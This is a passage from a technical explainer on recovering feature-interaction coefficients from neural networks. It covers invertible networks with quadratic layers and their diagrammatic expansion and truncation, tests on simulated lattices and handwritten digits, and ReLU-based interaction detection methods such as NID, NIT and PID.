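| 4 | A⁽⁴⁾ + 3A⁽³⁾·χ + A⁽²⁾·χ·χ |

In the two-variable example, the only nonzero entry of χ is c, through which x₁² contributes to the second variable. The degree-three row gives 2 × (−½) × c = −c, and the degree-four row gives −½c², as before.

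### Diagrams

With several layers, the contributions grow in number and become hard to track. Merger and colleagues track them with diagrams like those physicists use for interacting particles. They draw a coefficient of degree k as a dot with k lines, called legs, one for each slot.

In a linear step, each leg either grows longer (a factor of W) or ends in an empty circle (a factor of b). In a quadratic step, each leg either stays as it is or splits in two (a factor of χ). To find the new coefficient of degree k, we draw every possible resulting diagram and add up those with k free legs. The binomial factors in the formulas are the numbers of ways to choose the legs.

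The Gaussian distribution of the latent variables is drawn as a dot with two legs. A quadratic step can leave both legs alone, split either one, or split both. This produces diagrams with two, three and four legs, so the distribution gains third- and fourth-degree terms. Merger points out that the number of legs can also fall and rise again. A three-legged diagram may lose a leg to a bias in one layer and regain one by splitting in the next.

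The diagrams show that the network builds every higher-degree term out of pairwise ones. We can also use them to quickly estimate a term's size, because a term has as many factors of χ as its diagram has splits. A term of degree k has at least k − 2 such factors.

### How the degree grows

Each quadratic step can double the degree of the polynomial, so a network with L quadratic steps computes a map f of degree up to 2^L. The action contains the square of f, so its degree is up to 2^(L+1), or four for one step and eight for two. The preprint by Merger and colleagues also gives 2^(L+1) as the degree of the map, which should be 2^L.

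The number of coefficients grows much faster than the degree. For 100 features, a polynomial of degree four has about 4.6 million distinct coefficients, and one of degree eight has about 350 billion. The exact recursion still holds for deep networks, but it produces too many coefficients to store.

Merger and colleagues therefore discard every contribution with more than two factors of χ. Since a term of degree k needs at least k − 2 factors, this removes all terms above degree four. They argue that the entries of χ are usually much smaller than 1 in trained networks, so each additional factor makes a term smaller. Training tends to keep the entries small because later layers repeatedly square the outputs of earlier ones, and large entries would make the values explode. The truncation suits data that are close to Gaussian.

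With one quadratic step, the truncation removes nothing, and the coefficients are exact. To see its effect on two steps, we can extend the earlier example so that the second variable also acts on the first:

z₂ = x₂ + 0.3x₁², z₁ = x₁ + 0.3z₂².

The exact action has degree eight. Keeping at most two factors of 0.3 leaves, apart from the constant,

−½x₁² − ½x₂² − 0.3x₁²x₂ − 0.3x₁x₂² − 0.045x₁⁴ − 0.18x₁³x₂ − 0.045x₂⁴.

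The largest coefficient in magnitude among the discarded terms is −0.054, and the coefficient of x₁⁸ is only −0.0004. The approximation is good near the centre. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the exact value is −0.572 and the truncated value is −0.545.

Further out, small coefficients multiply large powers. At x₁ = −3 and x₂ = 0, the exact value is −3.98 and the truncated one is −8.15, so the truncated polynomial underestimates the point's probability by a factor of about 65. About 2% of the network's own samples have a lower probability than this point, so it is not especially unusual.

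The problem is worse along the line x₂ = −x₁, where the truncated polynomial equals −x₁² + 0.09x₁⁴. This grows without limit once x₁ is large enough, so it cannot be the log-probability of any distribution. It also assigns a higher probability to x₁ = 4 than to the centre. The truncated coefficients describe the interactions near the bulk of the data, but in general one can't generate data from them.

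Truncation can also change the coefficients that remain. Merger describes cutting at degree four and cutting at two factors of χ as equivalent, but they differ when there are biases between the quadratic steps. Contracting a leg of a term with three factors of χ with a bias can lower the term's degree to four or less, so the first cutoff would keep the term and the second would drop it. Even the pair coefficients are therefore approximate in networks with more than one quadratic step.

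These errors are at least easy to measure. Running the network forwards gives the exact log-probability of any data point, which we can compare with the value of the truncated polynomial.

### Keeping the tables manageable

With 100 features, even a fourth-degree table has 100 million entries if we list every ordering. If we pass it through a linear step using the direct formula, we compute each new entry from all 100 million old ones, which takes 10¹⁶ terms in total.

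Merger and colleagues reduce the work by splitting χ into simpler parts. For each variable that receives a quadratic contribution, χ contains a symmetric matrix of weights. Any symmetric matrix can be decomposed into eigenvectors and eigenvalues, which lets us write its quadratic function as a weighted sum of squares. The toy network of squaring units did this when it computed x₁x₂ from the squares of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. The whole of χ becomes a sum of terms of the form γ ⊗ β ⊗ β, where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vector β is the direction that the network squares. The vector γ has a single nonzero entry, which equals the eigenvalue and sits at the position of the variable that receives the square.

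Higher-degree tables also have this structure because they arise only through χ. Applying χ to a second-degree table gives a sum of products of three vectors, and applying it to a third-degree table gives a sum of products of one matrix and two vectors. A linear step can then transform the vectors and matrices separately, so the full table never has to be written out. For 100 features, this cuts the work from around 10¹⁶ operations to around 10¹⁰.

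Storage shrinks only if we drop the pieces with small eigenvalues. If we keep every piece, the number of pieces grows as d² and each piece of a fourth-degree table includes a d by d matrix, so the total still grows as d⁴. In the trained networks Merger and colleagues examined, the eigenvalues clustered around zero, although they spread out more in deeper networks. Their tests with up to 100 features kept every piece, so they do not show how much accuracy a cutoff would lose. Merger and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of pieces during training, which makes the tables smaller but the network less flexible.

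### Why other invertible networks lack a closed form

The change-of-variables formula applies to every invertible network, so we can always compute the log-probability of a data point. Getting a finite list of interaction coefficients is much harder, and most popular designs don't allow it.

The additive step has a determinant of 1 whatever function it adds, and Merger notes that the function could be another neural network. But the action will be a polynomial only if the function is. A cubic function would work; each leg could then split in three, and the degree would triple at every step.

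Affine coupling layers, a common alternative, also leave one half of the variables unchanged, but they multiply the other half by an exponential before adding anything. In the simplest case,

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ · exp(sx₁).

The determinant is exp(sx₁), and its logarithm, sx₁, is harmless. The trouble comes from squaring z₂, which gives

S(x) = −½x₁² − ½x₂² · exp(2sx₁) + sx₁ − ln 2π.

The exponential expands into an infinite series, so a single layer produces the terms −sx₁x₂², −s²x₁²x₂², −⅔s³x₁³x₂² and so on. For s = 0.3, these three coefficients are −0.3, −0.09 and −0.018, so a truncated series might still be useful near zero. In practice, though, s is usually the output of a neural network with its own nonlinearities, and the series would have to include those too. The exponential lets the determinant vary with the input, so the network is no longer restricted to a single peak.

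Spline layers have a different problem, because they divide the range of a variable into intervals and use a different formula in each one. A crude version sets z = x for negative x and z = 2x for positive x. Apart from a shared constant, its action is −½x² for negative x and −2x² + ln 2 for positive x, so even the quadratic coefficient depends on the sign of x. With eight intervals for each of 50 variables, there are 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, combinations of intervals, each with its own expression. The smoother splines used in practice also have slopes that vary within an interval, and the logarithm of a varying slope is generally not a polynomial.

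Merger and colleagues propose a more modest way to model distributions with more than one peak, which keeps the quadratic layers but replaces the single latent Gaussian with a mixture of several. The logarithm of a sum of Gaussians is not a polynomial, so the full action would lose its closed form, but each component would have its own polynomial and its own set of interaction coefficients.

For networks without a polynomial action, one can still differentiate the log-probability at a chosen point, which gives coefficients valid near that point. Merger mentions that one can instead draw samples from any generative network and estimate correlations from them, though correlations mix direct and indirect effects.

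## Invertible networks with quadratic layers: what was recovered and where it failed

The layer-by-layer calculation gives the interaction coefficients of the distribution a network has learned. Whether these match the coefficients of the process that generated the data depends on the training and on which distributions the network can represent. Merger and colleagues tested this on three kinds of simulated data with known coefficients. Merger's thesis also covers a test on handwritten digits, for which the true coefficients are unknown.

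### Data from a network of the same design

In the easiest test, a "student" network learned from the samples of a random "teacher". Both had one quadratic step, so the extracted coefficients were exact, and the student could in principle represent the teacher's distribution perfectly.

With 100,000 samples, the student's coefficients matched the teacher's entry by entry, up to fourth order. Merger reports accurate recovery from about 10,000 samples. With 1,000 samples, the student overfitted, matching its training data much better than fresh samples from the teacher. Its first- and second-order coefficients were still close to the teacher's, but its third- and fourth-order coefficients clearly differed.

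Merger and colleagues also compared the two networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. As the amount of data increased, the similarity approached 1 for the coefficients but not for the weights.

Higher orders need more data because their coefficients pick up more sampling error in total. Training adjusts each coefficient according to the difference between two averages of the corresponding product of features, one over the data and one over the network's own distribution, so any sampling error in the data average affects the coefficient. For a Gaussian variable with variance one, 1,000 samples give the average of x with a standard error of 0.03, but the average of x⁴ with a standard error of 0.31. A hundred times more data makes both errors ten times smaller. For products of different, independent features, the error in each average doesn't grow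 with the order, but there are far more of these products at higher orders.

### Why the network can learn only one peak

We saw that a constant determinant limits the network to one peak. To prove it, we start from the log-probability,

ln p(x) = −½|f(x)|² + constant.

The gradient of the log density is −J(x)ᵀf(x), where f is the network and J is its Jacobian. Since J is invertible, the gradient is zero only where f(x) = 0. The network is also invertible, so exactly one x satisfies this, and that point is the peak. The proof applies to any invertible network, with any activation function, that has a constant Jacobian determinant and a single Gaussian as its latent distribution.

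The same equation also rules out many distributions with a single peak. When x comes from the network's own distribution, |f(x)|² is a sum of d squared standard Gaussians, so the variance of ln p(x) is d/2, or ½ per feature, whatever the weights are. Suppose instead that the features are independent and each has log-probability −x⁴ plus a constant. This distribution has a single peak, but the variance of ln p(x) is ¼ per feature, so the network cannot match it exactly with any number of layers.

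### Random distributions with several peaks

To see what happens when the network can't represent the data, Merger and colleagues built a distribution with random coefficients up to third order and a negative x⁴ term for each feature, so that the probability falls off far from the centre. They confirmed that the distribution had at least two peaks by following the probability uphill from 1,000 random starting points.

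In a two-feature example, a network with five quadratic steps reproduced the triangular outline of the data but had one peak where the data had two. With ten features and three quadratic steps, many coefficients for combinations of different features were approximately right. Coefficients involving a single feature, such as those of x₁ and x₁², had the largest errors.

Despite these errors, samples from the network had nearly the right statistics. Merger and colleagues compared the cumulants of the samples and the data. Cumulants are averages of products with lower-order contributions removed. The first three orders, which are the means, the covariances, and the averages of triple products after subtracting the means, all agreed. The third-order cumulants of any Gaussian are zero, so the network had learned more than a Gaussian approximation. It learned the third order much later in training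 than the first two, so stopping early would mostly make the higher orders less accurate.

The peaks in this test seem to have been shallow. In the example Merger plots, the action varies by only a few hundredths along the line between two peaks, so the probability dips by a few percent at most. We therefore can't assume that the pair coefficients would be recovered as well in data with clearly separated clusters.

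### A lattice with known neighbours

The third test used 100 features on a 10 by 10 grid whose edges wrap around. Each feature interacts with its four neighbours and with itself, and has its own random linear term that represents an outside influence. Apart from a constant, the true action is

S(x) = −β [ ½(r₀ + 4) Σ xᵢ² − Σ xᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢxᵢ + u Σ xᵢ⁴ ],

where the sum over xᵢxⱼ covers neighbouring pairs. Merger and colleagues trained networks with one to three quadratic steps on a million samples.

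The linear terms and the neighbour couplings were accurate at every depth, even though the network had no prior information about which 200 of the 4,950 pairs are neighbours. The self-interactions were less accurate. The coefficients of xᵢ² were typically too negative, while those of xᵢ⁴ were not negative enough. Both terms keep a feature from moving far from zero, so an error in one can offset an error in the other. Cumulants up to third order, which Merger and colleagues checked on ten randomly chosen sites, approached the true values as the networks got deeper.

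The calculation from the previous section suggests why the xᵢ⁴ terms are hard to learn. In the two-variable example there, the term −½c²x₁⁴ came with a term −cx₁²x₂. In any network with one quadratic step, fourth-degree terms likewise come with third-degree terms. The lattice action has no third-degree terms, so a network with one quadratic step cannot reproduce it. Deeper networks have more freedom to cancel the unwanted terms.

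Merger and colleagues suggest that the networks were too shallow, and they estimate the necessary depth by counting parameters. A polynomial of degree four in 100 features has about 4.6 million coefficients. Each layer has 135,100 parameters: 50³ quadratic weights, 100² linear weights and 100 biases. A network therefore needs about 34 layers to have as many parameters as the polynomial has coefficients.

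This estimate is only a rough guide, as the paper acknowledges. The count treats x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ as separate products. If we count each product once, a layer has 73,850 parameters and the estimate rises to about 62 layers. On the other hand, the lattice has only 500 nonzero coefficients, so a network may not need to be able to adjust all 4.6 million independently. Even with enough parameters, the match would generally not be exact, because the variance of the log-probability would still be ½ per feature.

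Results on smaller lattices support the idea that depth helps. On a 4 by 4 grid, where the same count gives about six layers, the xᵢ⁴ coefficients were close to zero in shallow networks and grew towards the correct value with depth. Removing the outside influence on a 3 by 3 grid did not change the pattern of errors, so the influence was not the cause. For networks with more than one quadratic step, some of the error may also come from the extraction, which drops contributions with more than two quadratic factors.

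### Handwritten threes

In the fourth test, Merger compared two networks on grey-scale MNIST images of the digit three, with the pixels as features. One network had a single quadratic step, and the other was purely linear, so it could learn only a Gaussian distribution.

Some combinations of pixels hardly vary across the images, so an invertible network trained on the raw images would stretch those directions without limit. To prevent this, Merger added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel. It also added fresh noise of the same size to each training batch to reduce overfitting. During extraction, it dropped the components of the quadratic weights with eigenvalues below 0.01 to keep the calculation manageable.

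Most of the 80 million triple coefficients were small. The ten most positive and ten most negative connected pixels within small patches along the curved edges of the digit. A positive coefficient makes all three pixels more likely to be bright together, and a negative one makes this less likely. The hundred strongest triples of each sign also followed the edges, and images of the digit two gave similar results.

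The third- and fourth-degree self-interactions were also strongest at the edges, where a pixel is sometimes black and sometimes grey, so its distribution is lopsided. Pixels in the middle of the digit are mostly either black or white, so their distribution has two peaks. Neither network can represent this, and both instead broadened the distribution by giving these pixels a less negative x² coefficient.

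The added noise could have created some of the higher-order interactions. Adding noise amounts to summing out the original pixels, just as we summed out hidden units in a restricted Boltzmann machine, and this can turn pair interactions between non-Gaussian variables into higher-order ones. Merger argues that the noise cannot have had this effect, because a Gaussian distribution with Gaussian noise added is still Gaussian, but pixels aren't Gaussian. Judging by their location, the strongest triples probably reflect real structure in the digits, but their exact values describe the noisy images.

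### Effective theories

Physicists call a model an "effective theory" if it reproduces the relevant observations without containing the true microscopic interactions. Merger and colleagues apply the term to the networks in the multi-peak and lattice tests, whose coefficients have errors that partly compensate for each other.

Such a model can be badly wrong about individual terms. One example is a single feature drawn with equal probability from two Gaussians, centred on 1 and −1, each with standard deviation 0.5. Near zero, the true log-probability is 6x² plus a constant and higher powers of x. The x² coefficient is positive because the density dips between the two peaks. For one feature, a map with a constant determinant must be linear, so the network's best fit is a Gaussian with variance 1.25, whose log-probability is −0.4x² plus a constant. This fit matches the true mean, variance and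 third cumulant exactly, but its x² coefficient has the wrong sign.

The network's coefficients describe its own distribution, up to any truncation, so they are reliable for working out what it will generate. They can mislead a biologist who wants to know which nerve cells influence each other, because that requires the coefficients of the source, and the network's samples can look right even when its coefficients don't match the source's.

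When the true coefficients are unknown, comparing networks of different depths is a partial check on the recovered ones. In the lattice test, the neighbour couplings were correct at every depth, while the fourth-order self-interactions shifted as layers were added. Coefficients that change with depth are suspect. Stability alone is little evidence that a coefficient is correct, because networks of every depth can represent only distributions with one peak.

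The problem can also arise outside neural networks. *Quantum field-theoretic machine learning* (2021) uses a lattice model of the same type as in the third test, with couplings that vary from site to site. The model links only neighbouring sites but can absorb interactions over longer distances, so someone reading its couplings could mistake a distant influence for a local one.

*Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (2026) studies rules that update the state of each node in a network. It shows that, for binary states, any two exact descriptions of the same rule in the same variables contain the same sets of interacting nodes. A model limited to interactions of lower order than the rule's cannot represent the rule. The result is about dynamics rather than probabilities, but polynomial actions behave similarly. Two polynomials that agree everywhere have the same coefficients,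 but two that agree only approximately may not.

### Replacing the Gaussian with a mixture

Merger and colleagues propose a mixture of Gaussians for the latent distribution, so the distribution the network learns can have as many peaks as the mixture. If the components correspond to real states of a system, such as the two directions in which a magnet can align, separate coefficients for each state may be desirable.

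However, the component polynomials omit interactions that come from the choice of component. Suppose two features are independent with variance one in both components, and the components are centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with equal weights. Neither component has an x₁x₂ term. The action of the whole mixture is

S(x) = −½x₁² − ½x₂² + ln cosh(x₁ + x₂) + constant,

and expanding it around zero gives a pair coefficient of 1. The choice of component acts like a hidden unit connected to both features. With a mixture we therefore need the component weights and positions as well as the coefficients.

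Bouss, Nestler and colleagues tried a mixture on recordings from the visual cortex of macaque monkeys in *Characterizing Neural Manifolds' Properties and Curvatures using Normalizing Flows* (2025). One recording had 774 channels and lasted almost 23 minutes, while a camera tracked whether the monkey's eyes were open. The network's fit improved with the number of components but levelled off at three or four. Mixtures of Gaussians without a network fitted worse at every number of components up to ten, mainly because they missed a sharp triangular boundary in the data.

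Bouss and colleagues chose four components and didn't use the eye labels in training. One component mostly tracked open eyes and another mostly tracked closed eyes. The other two had low probability most of the time and seemed to cover transitions and leftover variation. The open-eyes component is number 4 in one section of the paper and number 2 in another. The result suggests that some components can match real states, but that a component needn't correspond to any state we could name.

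### Fitting a quadratic map afterwards

The network in this study had ten additive steps with a standard, non-polynomial activation function, so its action had no closed form. Bouss and colleagues approximated the trained network instead. For each component, they drew latent samples, ran the network backwards to produce data, and used linear regression to fit each output as a quadratic function of the latent variables.

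They judged the fit by comparing cumulants up to fourth order between the network and its quadratic approximation. These were strongly correlated for all four components, which is surprisingly good for ten nonlinear steps. Some of the largest deviations were in high-order cumulants involving several different variables, which are the most relevant to joint effects. The evidence consists of plots, with no overall error figure, so it is hard to say how much of the network's behaviour the approximation misses.

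Bouss and colleagues also fitted a map from latent variables to data, whereas computing the action, and therefore the interaction coefficients, requires a map from data to latent variables. A quadratic map may not have an inverse, and if it does, the inverse is generally not a polynomial. Their approximation does give exact formulas for its own cumulants, and they found clear third- and fourth-order structure, especially in component 4. But cumulants mix direct and indirect effects, as correlations do.

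A small example shows what this costs. Let x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ − 0.3z₁² and x₃ = x₂ + z₃, where the z's are independent standard Gaussians. The third-order cumulant of x₁, x₁ and x₂ is −0.6, and so is that of x₁, x₁ and x₃. But the action is

−½x₁² − ½(x₂ + 0.3x₁²)² − ½(x₃ − x₂)² + constant,

which has no term containing both x₁ and x₃. The action separates the direct effect on x₂ from the one that merely passes through x₂ to x₃, while the cumulants make them look identical.

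### Estimating the coefficients directly

One could find the interactions in the data without a network by fitting the coefficients of a polynomial action directly. The usual obstacle is the normalising constant, but several methods avoid computing it. For discrete variables, Merger mentions pseudo-likelihood, which fits the probability of each variable given the others, and interaction screening, whose training objective is convex and so has no local optima worse than the global one.

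For continuous features, we can fit the slopes of the log-probability, because the constant disappears when we differentiate. Score matching does this by choosing the coefficients that minimise the data average of

½|∇S(x)|² + ΔS(x),

where ∇S is the vector of slopes and ΔS is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²S/∂xᵢ². If S is a polynomial, the best coefficients solve a set of linear equations, and we can compute every number in those equations by averaging products of features over the data.

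Take the earlier feature with peaks at 1 and −1, and let S = ax² + bx⁴. The averages of x², x⁴ and x⁶ are 1.25, 2.69 and 7.80, and the equations become

5a + 21.5b = −2 and 21.5a + 124.75b = −15.

The solution is a = 0.45 and b = −0.20, which gives two peaks at about ±1.07. The volume-preserving network could only place one peak, at zero. The direct fit is much better, but it too is an effective theory, because the true log-probability contains higher powers of x.

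Direct estimators have also accurately recovered the couplings of φ⁴ theory, the model used in the lattice test. So it is possible to recover the self-interactions that the invertible networks got wrong.

Direct estimation is difficult because there are so many candidate terms. On the 10 by 10 lattice, only 500 coefficients need to be fitted if the neighbours of each site are known. If they aren't, including every term up to fourth order gives 4.6 million unknowns, and the matrix of linear equations for them has about 21 trillion entries. An invertible network doesn't need a list of candidate terms, and its weights tie the coefficients together, so it has far fewer parameters to learn.

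This saving depends on the order of the interactions. For 784 pixels, an unrestricted quadratic step has about 30 million distinct weights, compared with 80 million triples, so the network is only modestly more compact if we want nothing beyond third order. At fourth order, there are over 15 billion sets of four different pixels, and fitting them all separately is infeasible. The network also provides normalised probabilities and new samples, which a direct fit alone does not. If someone wants only the couplings and can narrow down the candidates in advance, direct estimation is usually better.

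A network can also help recover interactions without storing them in its weights. In *Higher-Order Interaction Reconstruction via Integral Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), a network learns only how a system's state changes over time, which smooths out measurement noise. The method fits the interaction coefficients explicitly in separate tables, so they don't need to be extracted from the network afterwards.

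Diffusion models aren't limited to a single peak, but they don't provide a polynomial. *Unsupervised Thermodynamics of Molecular Diffusion Models* (2026) trains one on configurations of a small molecule and compares the learned action and its slopes with reference values from a molecular simulator. This tests the action as a whole, not its individual interaction terms. The paper also warns against learning the molecule's action at the same time as the effect of an outside perturbation, such as a binding molecule, because each can compensate for errors in the other.

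## ReLU networks: ranking interactions by weight size

Most feedforward networks predict an outcome instead of modelling a probability, so we now look for interactions in the output. Because a ReLU network generally has no exact coefficients, Tsang and colleagues only rank interactions. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection (NID), scores sets of features by the sizes of the weights.

### Interacting features must meet at a hidden unit

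If a set of features interacts in the output, at least one hidden unit must depend on all of them. To see why, suppose every unit in the last hidden layer ignores at least one feature in the set. The output is a weighted sum of these units, so by definition it contains no interaction among the whole set.

Almost every weight in a trained network is nonzero, so nearly every unit depends on every feature, and this dependence alone doesn't rule out any interactions. Tsang and colleagues therefore measure interaction strength. They compute it only at the first hidden layer, where the incoming weights connect directly to the features.

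### The score

At hidden unit i, a set of features I gets the score

zᵢ × min |wᵢⱼ|, where j runs over the features in I.

The factor zᵢ measures the unit's influence on the output. To compute it, we multiply the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, then add up the paths. For all first-layer units together, this is a product of matrices of absolute values:

z = |w_out|ᵀ |W⁽ᴸ⁾| … |W⁽²⁾|.

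Suppose a unit feeds two units in the next layer with weights 0.5 and −1, and these feed the output with weights 1.2 and 0.4. Then z is |0.5 × 1.2| + |−1 × 0.4| = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The slope of a ReLU is never more than 1, so a change in the unit's value changes the output by at most z times as much. The actual effect can be smaller. When both later units are active, the output changes by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the change in the unit's value.

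The other factor summarises the incoming weights. Tsang and colleagues considered six averages: the maximum, root mean square, arithmetic mean, geometric mean, harmonic mean and minimum. They wanted one that is zero whenever a feature has zero weight, never falls when a weight grows, and responds less to changes in weights that are already large. These requirements rule out the maximum, root mean square and arithmetic mean. For example, if the incoming weights are 5 and 0, the second feature has no effect on the unit, but the maximum is 5 and the arithmetic mean is 2.5. They chose the minimum from the remaining three because, in an experiment on ten synthetic functions, it ranked more correct interactions ahead of the first false one than the other two did.

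A calculation for a single unit also supports using the minimum. Tsang and colleagues fitted the best quadratic polynomial to ReLU(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂) for features between −1 and 1. The size of the polynomial's x₁x₂ coefficient is between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller of |α₁| and |α₂|, so for one unit the score is nearly proportional to the size of this interaction coefficient.

That calculation assumes a bias of zero, and the score doesn't depend on biases. Over the same range, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3) is always on and therefore linear, yet it gets the same score as ReLU(x₁ + x₂). But rescaling a ReLU unit's weights in a way that preserves the function also preserves the score.

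### Ranking without testing every set

With 30 features there are about a billion possible sets. NID avoids scoring them all by taking only one set of each size from each unit, the one with the largest weights. Here is a first layer with three units and four features:

| Unit | z | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

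In unit A, features 1 and 2 have the largest weights, followed by 4 and then 3. Unit A therefore adds 1.8 to the score of {1, 2}, 0.2 to {1, 2, 4} and 0.1 to the full set. Unit B adds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 to {3, 4}, 0.6 to {2, 3, 4} and 0.2 to the full set. Unit C adds 0.5 to {1, 2}, 0.4 to {1, 2, 3} and 0.05 to the full set. The final ranking is {1, 2} with 2.3, {3, 4} with 1.4, {2, 3, 4} with 0.6, {1, 2, 3} with 0.4, the full set with 0.35, and {1, 2, 4} with 0.2.

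The shortcut can skip sets that matter. Features 1 and 3 both have sizeable weights in unit C, but {1, 3} never becomes a candidate because the shortcut takes only one pair from each unit, and in unit C that pair is {1, 2}. When Tsang and colleagues are interested only in pairs, they drop the shortcut and score every pair at every unit.

### The cutoff and the one-variable networks

The ranking doesn't include a cutoff, so Tsang and colleagues choose one by building a second model, a sum of small networks with one for each feature and one for each of the top K sets. They increase K until this model predicts held-out data as well as the original network did. This step requires training on data, so only the ranking comes purely from the weights.

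Main effects can also distort the score, which shows a false interaction if a hidden unit that helps to model the separate effect of x₄ has weights on other features too. Tsang and colleagues therefore tried adding a small one-variable network for each feature, trained jointly with the main network and summed with it at the output. A penalty on the main network's weights pushes main effects into these side networks.

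### Tests

The ten synthetic functions have ten features each and mix interactions of different orders. For each function, Tsang and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers on 10,000 of 30,000 data points. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | F₄ | F₅ | F₆ | Average of all ten |
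|---|---|---|---|---|
| NID, plain network | 0.85 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| NID with one-variable networks | 0.996 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Additive Groves | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| RuleFit | 0.689 | 0.797 | 0.811 | 0.764 |
| ANOVA | 0.563 | 0.544 | 0.780 | 0.721 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 0.634 | 0.625 | 0.730 | 0.698 |

Additive Groves, the strongest baseline, compares tree-based models with and without a given interaction. It did at least as well as NID on five of the ten functions, and its lower average comes mostly from F₅ and F₆. ANOVA and the hierarchical lasso assume quadratic models, which fit many of these functions badly.

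The one-variable networks helped on F₄, which has strong main effects, but hurt on F₆, where they approximated the three-way interaction √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²) with three separate parabolas. Excluding F₆, the version with one-variable networks scores 0.94 and the plain one 0.92.

In a larger test with 1,000 features and 950 true pairs, the AUC was 0.984. But with nearly 500,000 possible pairs, even an AUC this high leaves a true pair ranked below about 8,000 false ones on average.

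NID found about as many correct higher-order interactions before its first mistake as Additive Groves did, and ran orders of magnitude faster. It did much worse than Shooter, a method that assumes interactions are products, on data from a model with 200 features and product terms of up to five features. NID recovered 19–30% of the terms at each order, while Shooter recovered at least 96%. NID also tends to merge overlapping pairs, reporting x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ as one three-way interaction.

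On real data, Tsang and colleagues added the top-ranked interactions to a purely additive model and measured how much of the accuracy gap to the full network this closed. For California house prices, two interactions closed 99% of the gap, and the top-ranked one was longitude with latitude. For data on Higgs boson decays, 11 interactions of about four features each closed 98%. For a letter-recognition task, one interaction closed 101%, but it involved all 16 features, so the model that was meant to be simpler contained another unrestricted network.

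### When contributions cancel

Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

If x₁ + x₂ is positive, only the first unit is on, and if it is negative, only the second is. Either way the output is x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction. But each unit has z = 1 and incoming weights of size 1, so the pair's score is 2.

Changing the minus sign between the units to a plus gives |x₁ + x₂|, which does contain an interaction, but the score is still 2. As with the squaring units in the toy network, the two cases differ only in a sign, so keeping the signs would be enough to distinguish them here. In the quadratic fit described earlier, each ReLU has an x₁x₂ coefficient of 0.6, so the network's coefficient is 0 with the minus sign and 1.2 with the plus sign.

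Tsang and colleagues give this counterexample with general weights and note that random fluctuations make an exact match very unlikely in practice. However, a near match is almost as misleading. If the second output weight is −0.98 instead of −1, the score is 1.98 but the coefficient is only 0.012.

Sparsity penalties are a better defence. An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss, so it discourages weights that mostly cancel each other. The cancelling pair of units has six weights of size 1, which add 6 to this sum. If one-variable networks are available, they can compute x₁ and x₂ separately without any L1 penalty, so replacing the pair with them would lower the loss.

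In a plain network, the L1 penalty can have the opposite effect. If the features are never negative, a single unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) computes their sum with three weights of size 1, whereas separate units for x₁ and x₂ need four. The penalty favours the shared unit, which gives the pair a score of 1 even though the features don't interact.

The experiments don't show that sparsity is essential either. Tsang and colleagues got the same average AUC of 0.94 with an L1 penalty as with an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them zero. But too much L1 regularization can hurt detection. In *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the same ten functions and found that making the L1 penalty ten times stronger lowered NID's average AUC from 0.951 to 0.876. On F₆, the network trained with the stronger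 penalty learned separate main effects instead of the three-way interaction.

So a well-tuned penalty probably keeps cancellation from distorting the ranking in small networks trained for this purpose, but it doesn't help us read a network that someone else trained without a penalty.

### What a score leaves out

Even a correct ranking omits the sign and shape of each interaction. Units with incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) give a pair the same score, although their coefficients in the quadratic fit are 0.6 and −0.6. The score also does not distinguish a product from a kink. Tsang and colleagues recovered the shape of the longitude–latitude interaction by plotting the small network fitted to it in the cutoff step. Methods that convert the same networks into polynomials return signed but approximate coefficients.

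NID also misses interactions that first form in deeper layers. Take

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1).

When each feature is 0 or 1, the output is 1 only if both features are 1, so the features interact. But each first-layer unit has a nonzero weight on only one feature, so the pair's score is zero.

### Building the separation into the network

How much this matters depends on where networks form their interactions. Tsang, Liu and colleagues trained networks on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)* (2018). With L1 or L2 penalties, most first-layer units kept the two pairs apart, but nearly all the active second-layer units mixed all four features. This supports reading interactions from the first layer, at least for simple functions, and suggests that deeper weights would be hard to read this way.

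NIT addresses this by splitting the network after the first layer into separate blocks that meet only at the output. Trainable gates decide which features each block receives, and a penalty discourages any block from receiving more than K features. After training, the open gates show which features can interact. With K = 2, we can plot every block as a curve or a heat map, which also shows the sign and shape of each effect.

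The restriction lowers accuracy, though often only slightly. On bike-rental data, the error was 0.31 with K = 2 and 0.24 with K = 4, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary network. In predicting whether intensive-care patients would be readmitted, K = 2 gave an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.771 for the ordinary network. NIT needed 20 pixel values per block to match the ordinary network's 0.860 in telling cats from deer in small photographs.

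The shared-unit problem remains in *Neural Interaction Transparency* (NIT, 2018). One reviewer pointed out in the published NIPS reviews that a block can receive several features and merely add them, so the open gates give only an upper bound on the number of interactions. NIT also can't explain an existing network, because it has to be trained from the start.

### Ranking by persistence

Liu and colleagues kept ordinary networks but scored interactions differently. Their method, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), divides every weight's size by the largest in the network, then adds connections one at a time from strongest to weakest. A set of features becomes a candidate when connections first link it to the output through a given hidden unit, and stops being one when another feature joins. Its score rises with its persistence, which is the drop in weight size between these two events.

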